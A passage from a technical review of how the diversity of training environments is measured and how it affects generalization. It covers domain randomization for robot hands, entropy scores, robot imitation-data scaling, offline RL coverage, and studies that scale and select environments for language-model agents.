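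Even this comparison varies more than the width of the ranges, because ADR starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the agent improves. In another experiment, run only in simulation, OpenAI trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges taken from four stages of ADR. The wider the fixed ranges, the more slowly the policies learned, and ADR learned faster than all of them. Two training runs can therefore end with the same entropy and still produce very different agents.

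The results for the Rubik's Cube, again from ten attempts each, show a similar pattern:

| Training | Entropy | Successful moves | Full scrambles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | at most −0.569 | 1.8 | 0 |
| ADR, two weeks | −0.084 | 3.8 | 0 |
| ADR, XL | 0.467 | 17.8 | 1 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.479 | 26.8 | 2 |

The last two policies have almost the same entropy, and with only ten attempts, the difference between 17.8 and 26.8 could be due to chance. For these results, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the XXL policy used only cameras, its average fell to 12.8, although its training distribution was the same.

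ADR had a small advantage over hand-chosen ranges in estimating the block's position and orientation from images. After about 13 hours of training, the average errors on real images were 5.09° and 7.85 millimetres with ADR, compared with 5.19° and 8.53 millimetres with hand-chosen ranges.

OpenAI argues that the robot hand's network cannot memorize a separate solution for every environment if the ranges are wide enough. Because it has a memory, the network may instead learn to work out the current friction or weight while it handles the cube. In simulation, the hand eventually flipped the cube in about four seconds, 1.6 seconds less than its first flip took, and it slowed down again after the researchers erased its memory. The network was therefore adapting during the attempt, but the test didn't vary the ranges, so it can't show how wide they need to be for adaptation to develop.

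*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) introduced a later method, DORAEMON, which directly maximizes the entropy of the distribution of settings, subject to the agent still succeeding often enough. DORAEMON adjusts the whole distribution at once, whereas ADR widens one end of one range at a time. Without the condition on success, DORAEMON could choose the widest possible distribution, in which the agent might learn nothing.

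### Why entropy depends on units and lists

OpenAI divides the entropy by the number of settings to make generators with different parameters comparable, but the result still depends on the settings' units. If an object's width varies between 5 and 6 centimetres, the range is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In millimetres, the same range is 10 and its logarithm is 2.30. Settings can therefore vary even when the entropy is 0 or negative. A negative value only means that the ranges are narrower than one unit on average. If any setting is constant, its range is 0 and the entropy is minus infinity, however widely the other settings vary.

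The average entropy also depends on which settings are listed. Suppose two settings each have a range of 2, so the average is log 2 = 0.69. If a researcher then varies a third setting, previously constant and unlisted, over a range of 0.1, training becomes more varied but the average falls to −0.31. If the third setting had a range of 100, the average would rise to 2.00, even if that setting controlled only the colour of the wall.

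Entropies can be compared safely when the settings and units stay the same, as they do between ADR and hand-chosen ranges on the block task, but not between different tasks. For example, OpenAI's camera networks for the block had entropies of 0.92 to 1.42, but this doesn't mean their training was more varied than the robot hand's.

Dividing each range by the widest realistic range removes the problem with units. The entropy is then the average logarithm of the share of each realistic range that is covered, and its maximum is 0. But someone has to choose the realistic ranges, and an unlisted setting still has no effect on the result. In CoinRun, a list containing only obstacles, enemies and platforms would give a high score whether or not the coin ever moved.

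### Places, objects and demonstrations

Researchers can choose how many real kitchens and offices to visit, though they can't set the parameters of each one. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varies the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate tasks, and a robot learned to imitate them. In the main experiments, the robot had to pour water from a bottle into a mug or put a computer mouse on its pad. Testers scored each attempt out of 1.

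To vary objects, the researchers stayed in one place and collected 120 demonstrations with each of 32 bottles or mice. They trained 21 policies per task on different numbers of objects and demonstrations, then tested each policy 40 times with eight new objects. The best scores for both tasks were above 0.8 with eight training objects and above 0.9 with 32. When the robot learned to pour from eight bottles, using about 15 demonstrations per bottle gave much worse results than using all 120. With 32 bottles, about 15 demonstrations per bottle, or 480 in total, worked nearly as well as all 3,800.

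One experiment varied the place, using the same object in 32 places. Training in more places improved scores in new ones, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Doubling the demonstrations per place from about 60 to 120 made hardly any difference. New places were harder for the robot than new objects, and when there were few of either, adding places improved scores less than adding objects. Performance roughly followed a power law in the number of places or objects, so each doubling reduced the remaining shortfall by a similar proportion.

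The researchers recommend collecting demonstrations in as many places as possible, for example 32, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tested this on folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in about 90% of attempts in eight new places with new objects.

This design covers only 32 of the 1,024 possible combinations of place and object, about 3%. Each object appears in only one place, yet the robot did well with new combinations. In Pong, a similar link between two settings caused failures because the agent could infer what it needed to know about one setting from the other. The robot can't infer where the bottle is from a kitchen's wallpaper, so it still has to look for the bottle. Missing combinations therefore matter more when the link between settings gives the agent a shortcut.

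The study covers single tasks only. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) also compares different tasks, robot bodies and human demonstrators:

- The variety of tasks mattered more for transfer than the number of demonstrations per task.
- Data from several kinds of robot were not necessary for a policy to transfer to a different kind.
- Differences between demonstrators could make learning harder, particularly when they worked at different speeds.

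If one person reaches for a cup quickly and another slowly, the same camera image is paired with two correct movements, and nothing in the image shows which to copy. The researchers removed these differences in speed from the data, and performance improved substantially. They also consider variety from pauses and clumsy habits harmful. Their method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where the speed of a movement is part of the skill. An entropy score would count different speeds as diversity, just as it would count different kitchens.

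### Coverage of states and actions

The training data of a robot or agent also depends on what it did in each environment. This is especially important in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour and can't try anything new. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer et al., 2022) measures the variety of such records by *state-action coverage*, the number of distinct pairs of situation and action in the record divided by the number in a reference dataset.

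A maze with 50 squares and four possible moves on each has 200 pairs of square and move. An expert who always takes the same 12-step route produces 12 of these pairs, or 6%, however often we record the route. Someone who wanders at random may eventually produce almost all of them, but rarely reaches the exit quickly.

Which record is better depends on the learning method. Schweighofer and colleagues found that standard methods in the deep Q-network family, which estimate the value of every action, needed high coverage. These methods may greatly overestimate the value of an action that never occurs in the record, and nothing in the data corrects the mistake. Methods that keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour did well with either high coverage or high-scoring behaviour. When the recorded behaviour was very good, imitating it worked about as well as the best offline methods, or better.

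State-action coverage is therefore a useful predictor for some learning methods but not for others. Like other counts of distinct items, it counts near-duplicates as different. If each screen image counts as a separate situation, a cloud that moves by one pixel creates a new one. The maze doesn't have this problem because its squares are a natural list of situations.

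## Training language-model agents on many environments

The generators in the last two sections mostly produce variants of a single game or robot task. Developers of language-model agents also train one model in dozens or hundreds of different environments. Each environment has tools the agent can use, rules that determine what each action does, a task, and an automatic check of the result. In a simulated online shop, for example, the agent can search and click, its task may be to buy a blue kettle for less than £30, and a program checks the order.

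Because a program checks the agent's work, the agent can practise thousands of times without a human judge. Language models can also write the code for new environments. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about three minutes of GPU time and 220,000 tokens per environment. Papers now often give the number of environments as a measure of scale, as earlier papers gave the number of training examples. This number is another distinct count, so ten nearly identical booking sites count as ten environments.

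### More attempts, more tasks or more rules

People use the term "environment scaling" for several different things. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three ways of giving an agent more experience:

| What grows | What changes | Example in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories (records of attempts) | neither tasks nor rules | more attempts to buy the same kettle |
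| Tasks | goals, constraints or starting conditions | orders for other products |
| Environments | available actions, their effects, what the agent observes, or the feedback | database queries instead of clicks |

By this definition, 100,000 CoinRun levels are 100,000 tasks in one environment, because jumping works the same way in all of them.

Two environments with different code may still behave identically. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose measuring how different they are from the agent's side:

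d(E, E′) = max over π of D(P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E), P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E′))

Here z is the observation, action and feedback in one step, H is the number of steps, and D measures how much two probability distributions differ. The maximum is over a chosen set of policies π. Two shops that always respond in the same way have a distance of 0, even if their code differs. Changing only a shop's product names gives a positive distance because the agent sees different text, so a positive distance doesn't show whether the rules changed or only the content.

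Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that only new rules teach an agent to adapt to unfamiliar environments. They accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules. The evidence on this question comes from training experiments.

### Results in favour of more environments

RLVE (2025) is a collection of 400 text environments whose problems get harder as the model improves. Its developers report that models reasoned better after training on more of these environments. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), who followed the same design in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, report that every RLVE run used the same amount of compute. Longer training therefore can't explain RLVE's result.

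EnvFactory has 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of the language model Qwen3 on all 85 environments and on random subsets of 50 and 75. For all three sizes, scores on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use rose with the number of environments. They rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, and Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because later environments overlap with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had contributed equally.

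Xu and colleagues do not say how many tasks the smaller sets had or how much compute they used to train on them. The full set has 2,575 training conversations. If the number per environment stayed the same, the set of 50 environments had only about 1,500, and models trained on it received less training because the number of passes through the data was fixed. The scores may have risen partly because the larger sets gave models more data and more training.

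Their comparison with two other collections shows how little the count means across projects. The table gives the average scores of Qwen3-4B on four benchmarks:

| Collection | Environments | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 24.1 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 |

The collection with the most environments helped least. The collections also differ in task quality and training method, so this result is not evidence that fewer environments are better.

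Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, held the number of problems fixed. They used four environments, in which a model has to do different things with short programs:

- **Induction:** write a program that matches examples of inputs and outputs.
- **Deduction:** predict the output of a program for a given input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that produces a given output.
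- **Fuzzing:** find a valid input that makes a test fail.

They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems from each of four environments, with the same training settings. The model trained in four environments did better on two mathematics benchmarks, which are out-of-distribution for a model trained on code. It solved slightly fewer new programming problems on the first attempt but more within ten attempts.

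It also did better at mathematics than a model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, even though the real dataset was larger. The result was the same with Llama 3.1 8B. Real and synthetic problems also differ in style and difficulty, so the comparison of one synthetic environment with four is better evidence that variety helps.

Even there, the benefit might come from just one of the added environments. Deduction problems, in which the model predicts a program's output, require step-by-step calculation and so could be good practice for mathematics. Training a model on 20,000 deduction problems alone would test this. However, adding more real problems was not an effective substitute for adding environments. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance levelled off early with both sets.

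### When adding environments made agents worse

Zhu and colleagues got a different result with 200 *multimodal* environments, in which the agent sees images as well as text. The environments include mazes, Sudoku, card games and graph puzzles. They set aside 30 environments for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on increasingly large subsets of the rest. Every run used 7,680 training samples. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of environments, and at some sizes it fell.

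When the total number of training samples is fixed, adding environments leaves fewer samples for each. With 7,680 samples, 20 environments get 384 each, while 160 get 48. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 256 samples for every environment, so that total training grew with the number of environments. The success rate in familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. In the 30 held-out environments, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

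In the original test, "familiar" meant the 20 environments that were in every training set. If the repeat used the same definition, the model trained on 160 environments had as much practice in those 20 as the others did, and still did much worse. That would be strong evidence that the added environments interfered with learning. However, each training set contained all the smaller ones, so the decline may be due to the particular environments that were added late. Adding the environments in a different order could have moved the peak.

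The held-out percentages also don't fit the project's main results, where no model scored above 27 on the held-out environments, even with a larger model and a better training method. Scoring may differ between the two experiments, so only comparisons within each experiment are reliable.

The decline is surprising because the 30 held-out environments are a random sample of the same 200 that supplied the training environments, although Zhu and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. In the Procgen games, training on more levels from the same source reliably helped.

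### How environments interfere with each other

*Negative transfer* means that training in one environment lowers performance in another. To find out whether it comes from the tasks or from the images, Zhu and colleagues made two versions of the same six environments, one with images and one with text descriptions in their place. They trained a separate model in each environment, and one model on a mixture of all six:

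| Version | Average of separate models | Mixed model | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4% | 69.5% | −1.3% |
| Images | 48.4% | 43.2% | −10.7% |

Almost half of the drop in performance with images came from a small Sudoku, where accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.1%. The total number of training samples was again the same for all models, so the mixed model had only about a sixth as many in each environment. The text version had the same reduction and its performance fell little, but learning to read images may take more samples, so the comparison can't fully separate interference from lack of training.

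Tests of the separate models in the other five environments offer little support for the idea that images make negative transfer worse. Training lowered performance in nine of 30 cases with images, by at most 2.9 percentage points, and in only six cases with text, but by up to 5.5 points. The loss gradients provide more direct evidence of interference. With images, the gradients of some pairs of environments pointed in strongly opposed directions, so training in one would tend to undo learning in the other.

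Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied transfer between five text environments that differ more from each other. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft is about crafting items in Minecraft, ALFWorld simulates household tasks, and BabyAI is a grid world. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in one environment at a time. The table shows how many points its score changed in each:

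| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Transfer between tasks in the same environment was much stronger, and training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on hard ones by 60.1 points. This fits the distinction between tasks and rules, since training on more tasks prepares an agent for other tasks under the same rules but much less for new rules.

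Some of the transfer has a plausible explanation. An agent trained in SearchQA learned to search for key details, whereas the original model typed whole instructions into WebShop's search bar. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think an agent trained there came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

But negative transfer between two environments also depends on the model. When the team repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, training in BabyAI raised its WebShop score by 13.1 points rather than lowering it. The smaller model lost 8.7 points in ALFWorld, where the larger one had gained slightly. A list of conflicting environments compiled with one model may therefore be wrong for another.

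The order of training can also matter. A model trained in BabyAI and then in SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than one trained in the opposite order. Both models trained in the same set of environments, so any diversity score for that set would be the same. But when Xi and colleagues trained models in all five environments, the order made little difference to the final scores, and training in one environment after another worked about as well as mixing them.

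### Selecting environments by ability

Zhu and colleagues developed a method that looks for environments that require different abilities but don't interfere with each other. They call it *Ability-aware Environment Selection* (AES). It has four steps:

1. Collect 40 trajectories from each environment, half from Qwen3-VL-4B and half from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash.
2. Have another language model, GPT-5, split each trajectory into abilities, such as planning a path or checking a solution. GPT-5 also merges different names for the same ability.
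3. Build a profile of each environment that records how often each ability occurs and which abilities follow each other. Drop abilities with a frequency below 10%, and divide the rest into core abilities, which the task requires, and soft ones, such as formatting an answer.
4. Start with an empty set S and repeatedly add the environment e with the highest gain, until the set covers every core ability.

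The gain is

Gain(e | S) = λ₁ · NewCoverage(e, S) − λ₂ · Redundancy(e, S) − λ₃ · Conflict(e, S)

*NewCoverage* is the total weight of the abilities in e that no environment in S has yet, with core abilities weighted more than soft ones. *Redundancy* is the similarity between the profile of e and the most similar profile in S. *Conflict* depends on the average loss gradients g of the environments:

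Conflict(e, S) = max over e′ in S of max(0, −cos(g_e, g_e′))

It is 0 if no gradient in S points against the gradient of e, and 1 if a gradient in S points in exactly the opposite direction. Zhu and colleagues set all three λ to 1.

Suppose each core ability has a weight of 1. A chess puzzle adds two new core abilities, its profile has a similarity of 0.6 to the closest one in S, and its gradient has a cosine of −0.3 with that of another environment in S. Its gain is 2 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1. A maze that adds one core ability, with a similarity of 0.1 and no conflict, has a gain of 0.9, so the method picks the chess puzzle. Each penalty is at most 1, so coverage largely determines the choice early on, when many environments add several abilities, and the penalties matter more later.

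GPT-5 identified 72 core abilities in the 200 environments, and AES covered them all with 30 environments. Unlike G-Vendi, AES explicitly penalizes opposed gradients.

### Separating selection from the difficulty curriculum

Zhu and colleagues combined AES with a *difficulty curriculum*. At first, the agent gets text describing the image, the state of the game and the rules. The curriculum removes this help in stages, and within each stage the problems get larger, for example from a small grid to a big one. Their main result, an average relative gain of 143.2% over the original models, comes from using AES and the curriculum together and includes tests in the training environments.

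The held-out environments allow a fairer comparison. The table gives average scores out of 100 for 20 single-turn environments, where the agent answers once, and ten multi-turn ones, where it takes a series of actions. All trained models had 7,680 samples:

| Training environments | 4B model, single-turn | 4B model, multi-turn | 8B model, single-turn | 8B model, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
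| None (original model) | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 by description | 16.3 | 8.3 | – | – |
| 30 by code | 18.6 | 9.9 | – | – |
| 30 by AES | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| 30 at random, with curriculum | 18.7 | 9.0 | 22.3 | 10.3 |
| 30 by AES, with curriculum | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

Without the curriculum, choosing environments by AES instead of at random raised scores by 2.4 to 7.5 points. Adding the curriculum raised scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points with the random sets and by 1.1 to 4.6 points with the AES sets. In most of these comparisons, selection raised scores more than the curriculum did, and the curriculum helped more when the environments were chosen by AES. The random sets were already balanced across the categories assigned by the environments' creators, so balancing those categories was not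 enough to match AES selection.

AES's advantage over the full pool partly reflects the fixed budget. When each of the 170 environments got 256 samples, 5.7 times as much training in total, the 4B model scored 20.5 on single-turn tests and 9.8 on multi-turn tests, and AES was ahead by only 0.5 and 2.4 points. Since AES used far less training, the result is clearer evidence that it saves compute than that it improves performance.

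Coverage of abilities can't explain why AES worked better than the full pool, because the full pool includes every environment AES chose and so covers at least the same abilities. Tests of two AES variants suggest that the conflict penalty explains at least part of the difference. Without the redundancy penalty, the method chose 41 environments, and the 4B model scored 18.6 and 11.0. Without the conflict penalty, it chose 34, and the model scored 18.5 and 6.8, about the same as with random selection.

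The second variant also did no better than selection by code. Zhu and colleagues take the results for descriptions and code as evidence that surface features miss the abilities an agent needs. But ability profiles without gradients had no advantage over embeddings of the code. The selection rules also differed, with the embedding methods repeatedly picking the environment farthest from those already chosen. An equivalent test would add the conflict penalty to selection by code.

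GPT-5 derived the 72 abilities from all 200 environments, including the 30 held-out ones, so AES aimed to cover abilities that the test required. The multi-turn averages come from only ten environments, and Zhu and colleagues give no error bars, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

The selection also helped another model. The researchers trained InternVL3-8B on the same 30 environments without repeating the analysis. It scored 18.3 and 11.8 on the held-out tests, compared with 13.4 and 8.4 after training on the random set. This result is reassuring because negative transfer depended so much on the model in Xi and colleagues' experiments, but it covers only one more model.

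### What these studies measure

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey that shares several authors with the AES paper, conclude that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, while the evaluation of diversity remains under-researched. The studies above fit this description:

| Study | What it computes | What it asserts or leaves unmeasured |
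|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | ability coverage, profile similarity, gradient conflict, distances between embeddings | a single diversity score for a whole set |
| Xu and colleagues | number of environments, tools and subject areas | overlap between later and earlier environments |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | number of environments and problems | that four environments are more diverse than one |
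| Xi and colleagues | transfer between each pair of environments | how different the environments are |
| Zhang and colleagues | no distances in the main text | that new rules matter more than new tasks |

Xu and colleagues could probably test their explanation for the shrinking gains easily. Their software already compares embeddings of the tools' inputs and outputs to find tools that work together, and similar comparisons could measure how much a new environment repeats existing ones.

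Xi and colleagues list five properties of each environment, such as whether it shows the available actions and whether it requires knowledge of the world. A distance that counts the properties on which two environments differ would predict transfer badly. TextCraft and ALFWorld have the same five properties, yet training the 7B model in one raised its score in the other by only 2.5 to 4.9 points. SearchQA and BabyAI differ in all five, yet training in SearchQA raised the BabyAI score by 13.3 points.

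None of these studies correlates a diversity score with performance across many equal-sized sets of environments, as Yang's and Jung's groups did for fine-tuning data. AES comes closest, but it compares only a handful of sets, and its most important component measures whether environments conflict, not how varied they are.
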